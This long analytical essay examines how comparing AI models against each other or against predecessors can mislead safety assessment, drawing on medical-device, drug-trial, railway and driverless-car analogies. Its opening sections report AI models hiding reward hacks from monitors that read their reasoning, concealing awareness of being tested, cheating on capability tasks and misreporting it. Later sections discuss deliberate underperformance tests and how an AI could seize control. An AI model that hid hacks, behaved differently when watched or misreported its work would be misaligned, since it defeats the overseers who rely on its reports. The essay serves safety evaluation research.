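Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The training put pressure directly on the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

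A tester who compared the model before and after training by counting suspicious words would have called the later version much safer, although its solutions suggested the opposite. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the 100 but only 80 of the 126, so even a monitor that caught every mentioned hack would have recorded a 10% fall in hacking when it had actually risen.

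This happened with two versions of one model, which ought to be the easiest kind of comparison. It went wrong because training had changed what the tester was measuring. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible during training, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause.

Models from different developers also differ in how well they control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist. Gemini models in general have more of it than OpenAI's, according to Cheng. A tester who relies on reading models' reasoning may therefore miss more with a Gemini model than with an OpenAI model, even with identical tasks and equal care.

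AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and that in less than half of cases they described it as wrong. They often said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. A safety ranking based on these answers would favor models that misunderstand their rules or hide what they did.

The ranking of two models can also reverse if one suspects more often than the other that it is being tested. In an invented example, model A cheats in 10% of runs and model B in 20% when they don't suspect a test, and neither cheats when it does. During testing, A suspects a test in 10% of runs and B in 80%. The tester would see A cheat in 9% of runs and B in 4%, and would recommend B. In ordinary use, where neither model had reason to suspect a test, B would cheat twice as often as A.

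Testers could correct for this if they knew how often each model suspected it was being tested, but a model may not reveal its suspicion. Forkast describes GPT-5.6 Sol as having learned not to disclose its awareness of tests. Testers also can't simply add a fixed correction, because a model that guesses wrongly about what a test measures may look better or worse than it is. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately underperform. In one of the tests, the model sometimes tried to work out what the testers wanted, and in about 70% of those cases it was completely wrong about what they were measuring.

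Cheating also distorts tests of ability, which companies use to judge how much harm a model could do. In the study by Kouremetis, models with no instruction against cheating passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. Suppose a company wants to show that a new model is no more capable than an older reference model. If only the older model cheated, its inflated score could let a more capable new model pass the comparison.

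Auditors who read the records of each run can correct such scores, though they may disagree about how much cheating there was. Kouremetis contrasts the finding that 37.1% of passes involved cheating with an earlier finding by the US standards agency NIST of cheating in 0.3% of the records from a similar set of tests. The models and the ways of counting differed, so the gap between these figures does not measure how much two auditors of the same records would disagree. But NIST warns that evaluators increasingly have to consider loopholes in their tasks, because models may have learned to exploit them during training.

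### Are AI judges steadier when they compare?

No human team could read every answer in a large test, so evaluators often have one AI model grade another's work. The judge can score each answer alone or choose the better of two. The reactor instructors' results suggest that choosing should work better, but the evidence about AI judges is mixed.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave AI judges pairs of answers, then the same pairs in reverse order. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on only 65% of the pairs, and an early Claude model on 24%. The test was hard because both answers in each pair came from the same model and were often about equally good. Still, a judge whose verdict changes when the answers swap places is responding to their position. Evaluators can catch this by running every comparison in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie.

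Other errors are harder to catch. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave the weaker answers superficial features that judges tend to like. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of separate scores. Seeing two answers together may draw a judge's attention to whatever differs most visibly, as the drunk-driving conviction did for people comparing political candidates. But Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2024) found in *LLM Comparative Assessment* that moderate-sized open models agreed more closely with human ratings when they compared texts than when they scored them separately.

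All three studies used judges much weaker than today's, and they mostly concerned the quality of answers, not their danger. The result about superficial features is still worrying for safety tests. An answer can open with a warning and recommend consulting a professional, then give dangerous instructions. A judge might wrongly pick it as safer than a blunter answer that is less useful for causing harm. Scoring each answer against a list of dangerous details would at least direct the judge's attention to them.

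### Agents and systems that only answer questions

Some researchers want companies to stop building ever more capable agents and build a different kind of AI. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals in it. One use they suggest is helping researchers build even smarter systems more safely. They think using agents for this would be particularly dangerous.

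Bengio and colleagues do not assume that a system is harmless because it only answers questions. Suppose people ask whether a bank will fail, and training rewards the system for accurate predictions. If it predicts failure and the customers believe it, they will withdraw their money and the bank will fail. A system rewarded this way could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions, and it would then be influencing the world in pursuit of a goal. The researchers want to avoid this by fixing a training objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world, or by allowing only counterfactual questions, such as whether the bank would fail if nobody ever saw the answer.

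To seize control, an AI system would have to acquire a harmful goal, find a way to act on it, and get past the people trying to stop it. The proposed training is meant to make the first step less likely, and a system that can only answer questions has fewer ways than an agent to take the second. An expert who has no idea how likely any of the steps is might still accept that this design makes the first two less likely than they are for an agent, which is the case for ranking it as safer.

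An old objection is that answers can cause harm when people follow them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that people could not safely rely on a system that only recommends plans, because they might be unable to tell whether a very clever plan was dangerous. This weakens the second step of the argument but doesn't reverse it, because an agent can also persuade people to follow a bad plan, and it can carry out the plan itself.

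A second objection is that someone could turn the question-answering system into an agent. A short program could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve some aim and then carry out the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the question-answering system has a 0.1% chance, and there is a 30% chance that somebody converts the system into an agent as dangerous as the first. The risk from the question-answering design is then about 0.37%. It is still safer than the agent, but by a factor of less than three instead of ten. The agent would be the safer design if the converted system were much more dangerous than an ordinary agent, perhaps because nobody had built safeguards for a system that was never meant to act. If the converted system had a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk from the question-answering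 design would be about 1.3%.

Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will be more useful and capable because they can act without waiting for a person and choose what to learn from. If so, companies may build agents even if another design is safer. That is a strong reason to doubt that inventing a Scientist AI would greatly reduce the world's total risk, but it does not show that a Scientist AI would itself be more dangerous than an agent.

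Which design is safer also depends on the type of harm. A terrorist who wants instructions for making a virus may need only good answers, so a highly capable question-answering system could be as dangerous as an agent for this kind of misuse. The argument that the question-answering system is safer is much stronger for loss of control than for misuse.

Experiments on existing models can help only a little. Researchers could compare the harm a model does when it can act with the harm it does when it can only answer questions, but they would be testing a restricted agent, not a system that had never been trained to act. We also don't know whether the new kind of training would prevent harmful goals. That uncertainty affects only one of the two designs, so an error about it would not cancel out when comparing them. We can reasonably believe that a system that stays non-agentic is less likely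 to seize control than an equally capable agent, but we would need much more confidence to say that a real attempt to build one would produce the safer system.

### What have experts ranked?

Where nobody can run a test, a survey of experts is the obvious substitute. The Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues covered hazards, and other surveys have covered safeguards. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 51 experts whether they agreed that leading AI companies should adopt each of 50 practices. For each of five practices, including outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities, 98% agreed. These answers show strong support for all five practices but give very little indication of which would prevent the most harm. Asking the experts to choose between pairs of practices would have required them to make that judgment.

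Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) came closer to a ranking in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They asked 76 experts about 27 safeguards and which combinations they would prefer. Three safeguards stood out: reporting incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. More than 60% of the experts rated these three as effective in each of four areas of risk, and each appeared in more than 40% of the preferred combinations. The experts agreed moderately on which safeguards are promising, but their answers do not establish how much any of them reduces risk.

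None of these three surveys asked experts to rank designs, such as agents and systems that only answer questions, by safety. Such a survey should let people answer "I can't say" and should ask separately about misuse and loss of control. It should also ask what the experts had read, because experts who had all learned the same few arguments could all agree and still add little independent evidence, as happened with the state rankings modeled on EPA's.

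## What happens when each AI model is compared only with the last one or with a rival's?

Even if each model is compared accurately with the one before it, risk can grow over many releases. This growth is called baseline drift. Suppose a company will release any model that is at most 10% riskier than its previous one. If each release is exactly 10% riskier, the tenth will be about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as risky as the model the company started with, even though every release followed the rule.

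| Release | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 10% |
| 5th | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 10% | 159% |

The steps may also be too small to detect. If the starting model misbehaves in 5% of test runs, the company would need about 31,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5.5%. If misbehavior grew in line with the risk, the tenth release would misbehave in about 13% of runs, and the company would need only about 200 runs of each model to have the same chance of detecting the rise since the starting model. A company that keeps its old models and retests them can find an increase that it would miss by comparing each release only with the one before.

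Total risk grows even faster if people keep using the old models. If the starting model and all ten releases are used equally and their risks add up, the total is 18.5 times the original risk. A company can switch off an old model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

### Small additions to a large total

Comparing a model only with its rivals can hide a large risk, even if the level of risk stays the same over time. Suppose three developers are each 80% likely to cause a catastrophe, independently of the others. Each looks no worse than its rivals, but the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the chance that at least one does is 99.2%.

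| Number of developers | Chance of a catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80 points |
| 2 | 96% | 16 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 3.2 points |

Each of the three developers can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points to the risk from the other two. These contributions total 9.6 points, so no developer's marginal risk includes the other 89.6 points. If one developer stopped, the danger would hardly fall, but if all three stopped, it would disappear.

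Marginal risk is much less misleading when the risks are small. If each of three developers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97% and each would add 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third. Marginal risk understates each developer's contribution more as catastrophe becomes likelier, which is when false reassurance does the most harm. It also understates contributions when the developers' risks are linked. If all three used the same training method, and it had an 80% chance of failing for everyone at once, the total would be 80% and the third developer would add nothing.

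Courts have already faced cases in which each of several parties could argue that the harm would have happened without it. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable, although no single mine could have prevented the illness. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims, particularly if they recognized a risk, added safeguards, and then weakened them because a rival had none.

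### Why would a careful company let its baseline move?

The companies that compare themselves with rivals argue that a safeguard is justified only if it makes the world safer. If a terrorist can get the same help from another company's unprotected model, blocking the request may only send the terrorist there. The safeguard would still cost money, slow down the product and block some harmless requests.

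Anthropic extends the argument to whole development programs. It says in its policy that a responsible developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research and let less careful rivals set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Marginal risk is also a reasonable measure when most of the harm doesn't involve AI. People launched cyberattacks long before they had AI models, so the total number of attacks is a poor measure of what a model contributes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends marginal risk for such harms, as long as developers state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The same paper warns about including systems that rivals are *expected* to release in the baseline, because each company could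 then justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others will.

The argument about the terrorist is valid if its assumptions hold, but Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish them.

A model's capabilities can be hard to judge even with full access to it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not say definitively whether the model had passed the threshold that required stronger protections, but it added them anyway. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on press releases that exaggerate performance or on tests it can't reproduce. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure is likely to judge its own safeguards generously and its rivals' harshly, so its errors tend to favor lowering protections.

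Whether lowering a company's safeguards would raise the total risk depends on what attackers do. The total stays the same only if they know that a rival's model would help them, can switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. In an invented example, 60 would-be attackers a year try company A's model and 40 try company B's. A's safeguards block 90% of attempts and B has none. If everyone whom A blocks moves to B, all 100 get help, just as they would if A had no safeguards. But if half of the 54 blocked attackers give up and the rest move to B, only 73 get help. Removing A's safeguards would then raise the number to 100, an increase of 37%.

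The argument fails for accidents even if attackers always switch models. People who receive dangerous health advice, or whose chatbot encourages a delusion, were not looking for the model most likely to harm them. If two companies have equal numbers of users and only one has safeguards, removing those safeguards doubles the number of people exposed. Williams and colleagues add that several models outside human control could exchange code and strategies, so their combined danger could exceed the sum of the dangers they pose separately.

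They also warn that standards could erode even if every assessment is accurate. The least responsible company could set the level for everyone, or many companies could make small reductions that nobody adds up. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival it cites would slow the first of these, but a company can keep that promise and still lower its safeguards a lot. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains this promise, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

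Anthropic's recent policy change supports this warning only in part. GovAI points out that Anthropic weakened none of its existing safeguards when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, but it dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and it turned some stronger future protections into recommendations for the whole industry. The old policy started from strict requirements that Anthropic could relax if rivals were lax, while the new one starts from weaker requirements that Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. GovAI considers the new approach more honest, because the clause that let Anthropic relax its requirements gave it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

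### A world without modern AI, or a world full of it?

Two companies can report very different marginal risks for the same model if they use different baselines. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. In the first table above, the tenth model adds 159% to the risk when measured against the starting point, but only 10% when measured against the ninth model. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent in their policies about which kind of baseline they meant.

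They warn that under a post-AI baseline every model can look safe while the combined danger becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes too high. Stating the baseline takes little effort and would immediately make the figures easier to interpret, but it would not stop the risk from growing.

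The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls the same process "risk creep". The Forum thus accepts that many small increases in risk, each below the limit for a single model, could add up to a large one. It does not settle which baseline developers should use, but one option it mentions is a commitment to keep safeguards at least as strict as the industry's current ones. That would prevent a race to weaken safeguards, though the same safeguards may not be enough for a more capable model.

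A comparison made at release can also become outdated without any new release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that users can retrain a downloadable model in ways that weaken its protections. A company that uses such a model as its baseline has to decide whether to compare its own model with the published version or with the most dangerous version people have made since.

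### Medical devices that resemble earlier devices

American medical regulators have made comparisons of this kind for about fifty years. Under a 1976 law, a manufacturer can sell many moderate-risk devices by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that each is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate, instead of proving directly that it is safe and effective. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety.

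Once the FDA clears a medical device by comparing it with an older one, the new device can serve as the comparison, or predicate, for the next. These chains can lead back to devices sold before 1976, most of which the FDA never reviewed for safety. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ancestry of one artificial hip, DePuy's ASR XL, through 95 devices and more than five decades. The FDA cleared the hip without requiring a clinical trial of it. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

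One failure can't show how well the whole system works, and recall figures are easy to misread. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, studied 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 of devices that could cause serious harm or death. The FDA had cleared 71% of these devices by comparison with earlier devices and given 19% full approval. But it clears thousands of devices a year by comparison and fully approves only a few dozen new ones, so most recalls would involve cleared devices even if clearance worked well. Fully approved devices also tend to be more dangerous, so comparing recall rates wouldn't be a fair test of the two procedures either.

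A later study, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023), gives better evidence that danger can pass from one device to the next. It examined devices that had the most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021. Among those with predicates the researchers could identify, about 44% had a predicate with the same kind of recall. New devices based on such predicates were about six times as likely to have a serious recall as matched devices without them. Some types of device are always risky, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a manufacturer can often use a predicate even after a voluntary recall, so the law doesn't reliably remove a bad baseline.

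The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine to review the system. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the institute concluded that clearance by comparison was not a reliable way to screen devices for safety and effectiveness, and could not become one, because the law requires only that a device be equivalent to its predicate. The institute could not tell whether the cleared devices were generally unsafe, because the data on their performance after clearance were too poor. It recommended replacing the system, but the FDA disagreed and kept it.

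AI companies that compare each model with the last would have the same difficulty if nobody had judged the first model's risk. The EU's code avoids this by requiring a full assessment of new reference models, but its exception for models already on the market resembles how the US treated medical devices sold before 1976.

### When does "not much worse" become much worse?

In drug trials, giving patients a placebo can be unethical when an effective drug exists, so researchers may test whether a new drug is "non-inferior", meaning not worse than the existing drug by more than a chosen margin. If each new drug is compared only with the last, the share of patients cured could in theory fall from 80% to 70%, then 60%, until doctors prescribe something useless, a decline statisticians call "bio-creep".

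Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated series of non-inferiority trials in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*. They varied how good the new drugs were, which existing drug researchers chose for comparison, and whether that drug's effect changed between trials. Bio-creep was rare except when the effect changed.

A well-designed trial makes drift unlikely because it accepts a new drug only if the data rule out, with high confidence, that the drug is worse by the full margin. Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points and the trial is large enough to accept an equally good drug 90% of the time. It would then accept a drug that is 5 points worse about 37% of the time, and a drug that is 10 points worse only 2.5% of the time. Four drugs in a row, each 10 points worse than the last, would all pass by chance less than once in a million attempts.

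Safety tests for AI lose this protection if a company releases a model whenever the results show no statistically significant increase in misbehavior. With 200 runs of each model, a new model with a true misbehavior rate of 10% would pass about half the time against an old one with a rate of 5%. Running fewer tests would make it even easier to pass, whereas under a non-inferiority rule it would make it harder.

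AI is also more exposed to the condition that caused drift in the simulations, which is that the older product becomes less effective over time. An antibiotic can lose its effect as bacteria become resistant, and a new drug that is nearly as good may then be nearly useless. Similarly, attackers learn to get around a model's safeguards. If a company relies on last year's finding that its old model was safe, it could correctly show that its new model is no worse even though neither is safe now.

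The simulations may also be too reassuring because AI developers deliberately make each model more capable, whereas drug companies don't try to make each drug less effective than the last. If greater capability makes models more dangerous, most changes will increase the danger, and even a strict test will let some of them through.

Under the FDA's guidance on these trials, researchers should base the margin on how much better the existing drug is than a placebo, which ties the comparison to what happens without the drug. A pre-AI baseline serves a similar purpose for AI models. Researchers could, for instance, give one group of volunteers the new model and another only an internet search engine, then measure how much further the first group gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task.

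### The railway rule

GAMAB, the European transport principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones, allows no margin for a higher total risk, but it does allow individual risks to rise. Suppose an existing metro line causes two deaths a year at its doors and three in collisions. A driverless line with the same traffic could cause three deaths a year at its doors and one in collisions and still qualify, because the total falls from five to four.

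If the comparisons are accurate and the baseline is always the best existing system, risk can't rise from one system to the next. So comparing new systems with old ones leads to drift only if small increases are allowed, errors favor the new system, or the baseline can get worse. Railway operators can also check their comparisons against decades of accident records, which AI developers can't do for catastrophes.

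EU Regulation 402/2013, on railway risk assessment, adds another protection. Engineers may justify a change by comparing it with a reference system only if that system has proved acceptably safe in use, would still qualify for approval today, and has similar functions and operating conditions. This prevents them from using an obsolete design as the baseline just because it was once approved, as could happen with some old medical devices.

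Even this rule limits the danger of each system, not the total danger. A city that builds a second line exactly as safe as the first, and carries twice as many passengers, should expect twice as many accidents. Likewise, an AI model that is as dangerous per conversation as the last will cause ten times the harm if people use it ten times as much.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline reduce its safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers. They found closer parallels in biosecurity, where one more laboratory studying a virus may add fairly little risk if several already do. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, so someone outside them can decide when there are too many.

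### Can anything stop the drift?

The simplest remedy is to keep the baseline at a fixed date. Anthropic's policy does this for one danger, advanced help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The test is whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a scarce expert it would otherwise have to recruit. As an example of a baseline, the policy gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If Anthropic keeps that date, small increases from successive models will be counted together.

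A fixed baseline has drawbacks, though. The Frontier Model Forum thinks that such a baseline could hold a developer back while less careful rivals continue, and that a single company might be unable to keep to it without industry-wide standards. The world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a model that gives the same help as an older one may do less harm if hospitals and laboratories have improved their defenses.

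Comparison with a fixed reference also becomes less accurate with time. An agent that runs a laboratory's equipment for a week has little in common with a 2023 chatbot, so fewer of the assessors' errors will cancel. A company can reduce the problem by comparing each model with both its predecessor and the fixed reference. The first is better for finding recent changes, and the second for finding changes that build up slowly.

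A cap on the cumulative increase over the fixed baseline would limit how much risk could build up across releases. If no model could be more than 50% riskier than the baseline, a company that used its full 10% allowance each time would have to stop after four releases, since a fifth would bring the increase to 61%. The cap should apply over time as well as across releases, or a company could release many slightly different models in quick succession. It would also have to cover the whole industry, because if ten companies each add 1% to the total risk every month, the total grows by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year.

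*CENTRY* (2026) proposes something similar, a "risk budget" that limits how much risk each component of an AI system may contribute. That would make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous component behind a safe one, but it doesn't limit how much risk can grow from one release to the next.

Any cumulative cap requires assessors to know the *ratio* between two risks, which is much harder to estimate than which risk is larger. When nuclear instructors compared operators' mistakes, the same answers implied that one mistake was 5 times or 6,000 times as likely as another, depending on the anchors. A company could cap something it can measure, such as the share of test runs in which a model misbehaves, but it would then need evidence that the danger rises in proportion to that share. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*,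 advise leaving a margin of safety for such uncertainties. The danger a cap allows also depends on the risk of the reference model, since a 50% increase matters far more if the original risk was 1 in 100 than if it was 1 in a million.

Periodic review of absolute risk is the only one of these remedies that addresses whether the starting point was acceptable. Anthropic's policy requires a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how rivals' models affected the decision. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors, must approve the report. These requirements make it harder for the company to use the argument quietly, but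 they still let it proceed.

Outsiders need a clear standard to judge such reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that every company it assessed scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms others could verify. Without such a definition, a review can record that risk has grown, but nobody can say whether it has grown too much.

In an external review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR, which had access to extensive private data, thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A comparison with the previous model might have shown only another small step.

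METR had much less access when it reviewed a different section. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's report, and the company could veto publication. It didn't use the veto or remove anything, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who sees only the company's account can find faults in its reasoning much more easily than evidence it left out.

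An absolute risk assessment can also rely partly on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful aims that testers have not found. One of its four supporting claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such aims unlikely in the new ones. The other three concern deliberately adversarial training experiments, the way Anthropic trained these models, and direct tests of their behavior. The report also acknowledges that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. If they did, earlier models would be a poor guide to new ones, and the conclusion would depend on the other three claims.

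## Which decisions can rest on a comparison alone?

Some decisions need only a comparison, which takes much less work than a full assessment of absolute risk. Suppose a hospital must buy one of two AI systems to replace its prescription-checking software. If both cost the same and do the job equally well, the hospital can buy the safer one without knowing how dangerous either is. But if it could also manage without a new system, it would need to know roughly how much harm to expect from buying one, so that it could weigh that harm against the benefits.

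Even a choice between two systems can depend on how much riskier one might be, not just on which is probably safer. Suppose the hospital is 90% sure that system B has half the risk of system A, but sees a 10% chance that B has a hidden fault that makes it 20 times as risky as A. B is very probably safer, but its expected risk is 2.45 times A's (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20). A survey that asks experts only which system is safer would miss this.

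A ranking can also mislead someone who is choosing several safeguards. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems*, argues that working down a priority list may not produce the best set of measures when their uncertain benefits are correlated. Suppose a company can afford two of three safeguards. Two are monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Each stops 90% of harmful actions, but both miss the same 10%, where the reasoning is misleading. The third safeguard restricts what the model can access and stops 80%. If the company followed the ranking, it would pick the two monitors, and 10% of harmful actions would get through. If it combined one monitor with the access restriction, and their failures were independent, only 2% would.

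### Half of what?

The value of a safer design depends on how dangerous the original was. Suppose a new design halves the chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, and a government would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

| Original risk | Risk of the safer design | Expected deaths prevented | Worth paying up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 50 | $500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05 | $500,000 |
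| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 million | 0.00005 | $500 |

The safer design is half as risky in every row, but the reduction in risk is a million times larger in the top row than in the bottom one. In the top row, the safer design still has a 1 in 20 chance of killing 1,000 people, so the government should probably reject both designs. In the bottom row, it might reasonably accept either and buy the cheaper one.

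A rough estimate of the absolute risk is often enough. If the safer design costs an extra $1 million, it is worth buying when the original risk is above 1 in 5,000. The government doesn't need a precise estimate if all the plausible estimates are on the same side of that figure.

### What did Homeland Security add to its ranking?

When the US Department of Homeland Security compared threats that cross the country's borders, including terrorism, smuggling, and the spread of diseases and pests, it needed to know more than their order. According to *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, the department didn't have time for methods that score each risk on many attributes. It considered the holistic ranking method that researchers had tried on the fictitious school, but an order would not have shown whether the top risk was materially worse than the bottom one, or which risks stood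 out from the rest.

Two invented sets of scores show the problem:

| Rank | Scores if the risks are similar | Scores if one risk stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 95 | 20 |
| 3 | 90 | 4 |
| 4 | 85 | 1 |

The order is the same in both columns, but only in the right-hand one does it make sense to concentrate on the top risk.

The department's analysts therefore converted the order into a ratio scale, on which a risk with twice the score is twice as large. A group can build such a scale by giving the top risk 100 points and scoring the others in proportion. The analysts could then pick out the risks that deserved further analysis.

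People find it harder to judge ratios than to rank items, so the scores were probably less reliable than the ranking. They may still have been good enough for this purpose, because the further analysis could correct some of the mistakes. But ratio scores don't give the absolute size of the risks either. If all four risks in the example were ten times as large, their scores would be the same.

### Turning a ratio into a level

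An anchor, like those in the reactor study, can turn a ratio into a level. On a logarithmic scale the calculation is an addition:

> log(risk of B) = log(risk of A) + log(risk of B ÷ risk of A)

Suppose assessors think an older AI model, A, has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, but the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, a 100-fold range. After careful tests, they conclude that a new model, B, is between about 6 and 17 times safer than A, a roughly threefold range, with a best estimate of about 10. Their best estimate of B's risk is then 1 in 100,000 per year.

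On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the range for A is 2 units wide and the range for the ratio is 0.48. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, the range for B is √(2² + 0.48²), or 2.06 units wide. It runs from roughly 1 in 1.1 million to 1 in 9,400, a factor of about 114.

| Uncertainty about A | Uncertainty about the ratio | Uncertainty about B |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 100 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 114 |
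| Factor of 100 | None | Factor of 100 |
| Factor of 10 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 13 |
| None | Factor of 3 | Factor of 3 |

Almost all the uncertainty about B comes from the anchor. If the assessors tested both models until they knew the ratio exactly, the uncertainty about B would fall only from a factor of 114 to a factor of 100. If the law set a limit of 1 in 100,000, the assessors would still think B equally likely to be above or below it.

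A factor of 100 is also optimistic for AI catastrophes, because the skeptical and concerned forecasters in the adversarial collaboration gave estimates that differed 250-fold. Nobody knows whether the true risk lies between their estimates. For now, a developer that shows its new model is safer than its old one has learned very little about whether the new model is safe enough.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

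Comparisons are much more informative when the baseline has been measured. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same areas. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, so the study is independent of Waymo. They found that the taxis had 68% fewer of the crashes people normally report to the police, per mile driven. TechSpot gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans.

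The human rate comes from about 222 billion miles of driving, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so chance hardly affects it. Waymo's rate comes from 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate is probably between 1.0 and 1.6 crashes per million miles, so the top of the range is less than twice the bottom.

The latest peer-reviewed figures come from Waymo's own researchers, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. *Do time of day and day of week matter* covers 127 million driverless miles in four counties up to September 2025. It compares Waymo's cars with people driving in the same places at the same times of day and week.

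| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 77% to 88% |
| Airbag deployed | 86% | 80% to 93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% | 78% to 100% |

The choice of baseline matters even here. Waymo's cars drive more than most people do late at night and in dense areas, where crashes are more common. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that people who drove at those times and places would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. If those factors apply to injury crashes, the same record would be only about 69% to 75% better than the average driver's. The baseline matched for time and place is the right one for asking whether a passenger would have been safer with a human driving the same trip.

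The age of the human-driven cars matters too. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety aids. Its claims were therefore 8% of the first baseline and 10% of the second, so its relative claim rate was a quarter higher when compared with the newest cars. TechSpot points out that the average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or distracted, so a sober and attentive driver would be an even stricter baseline.

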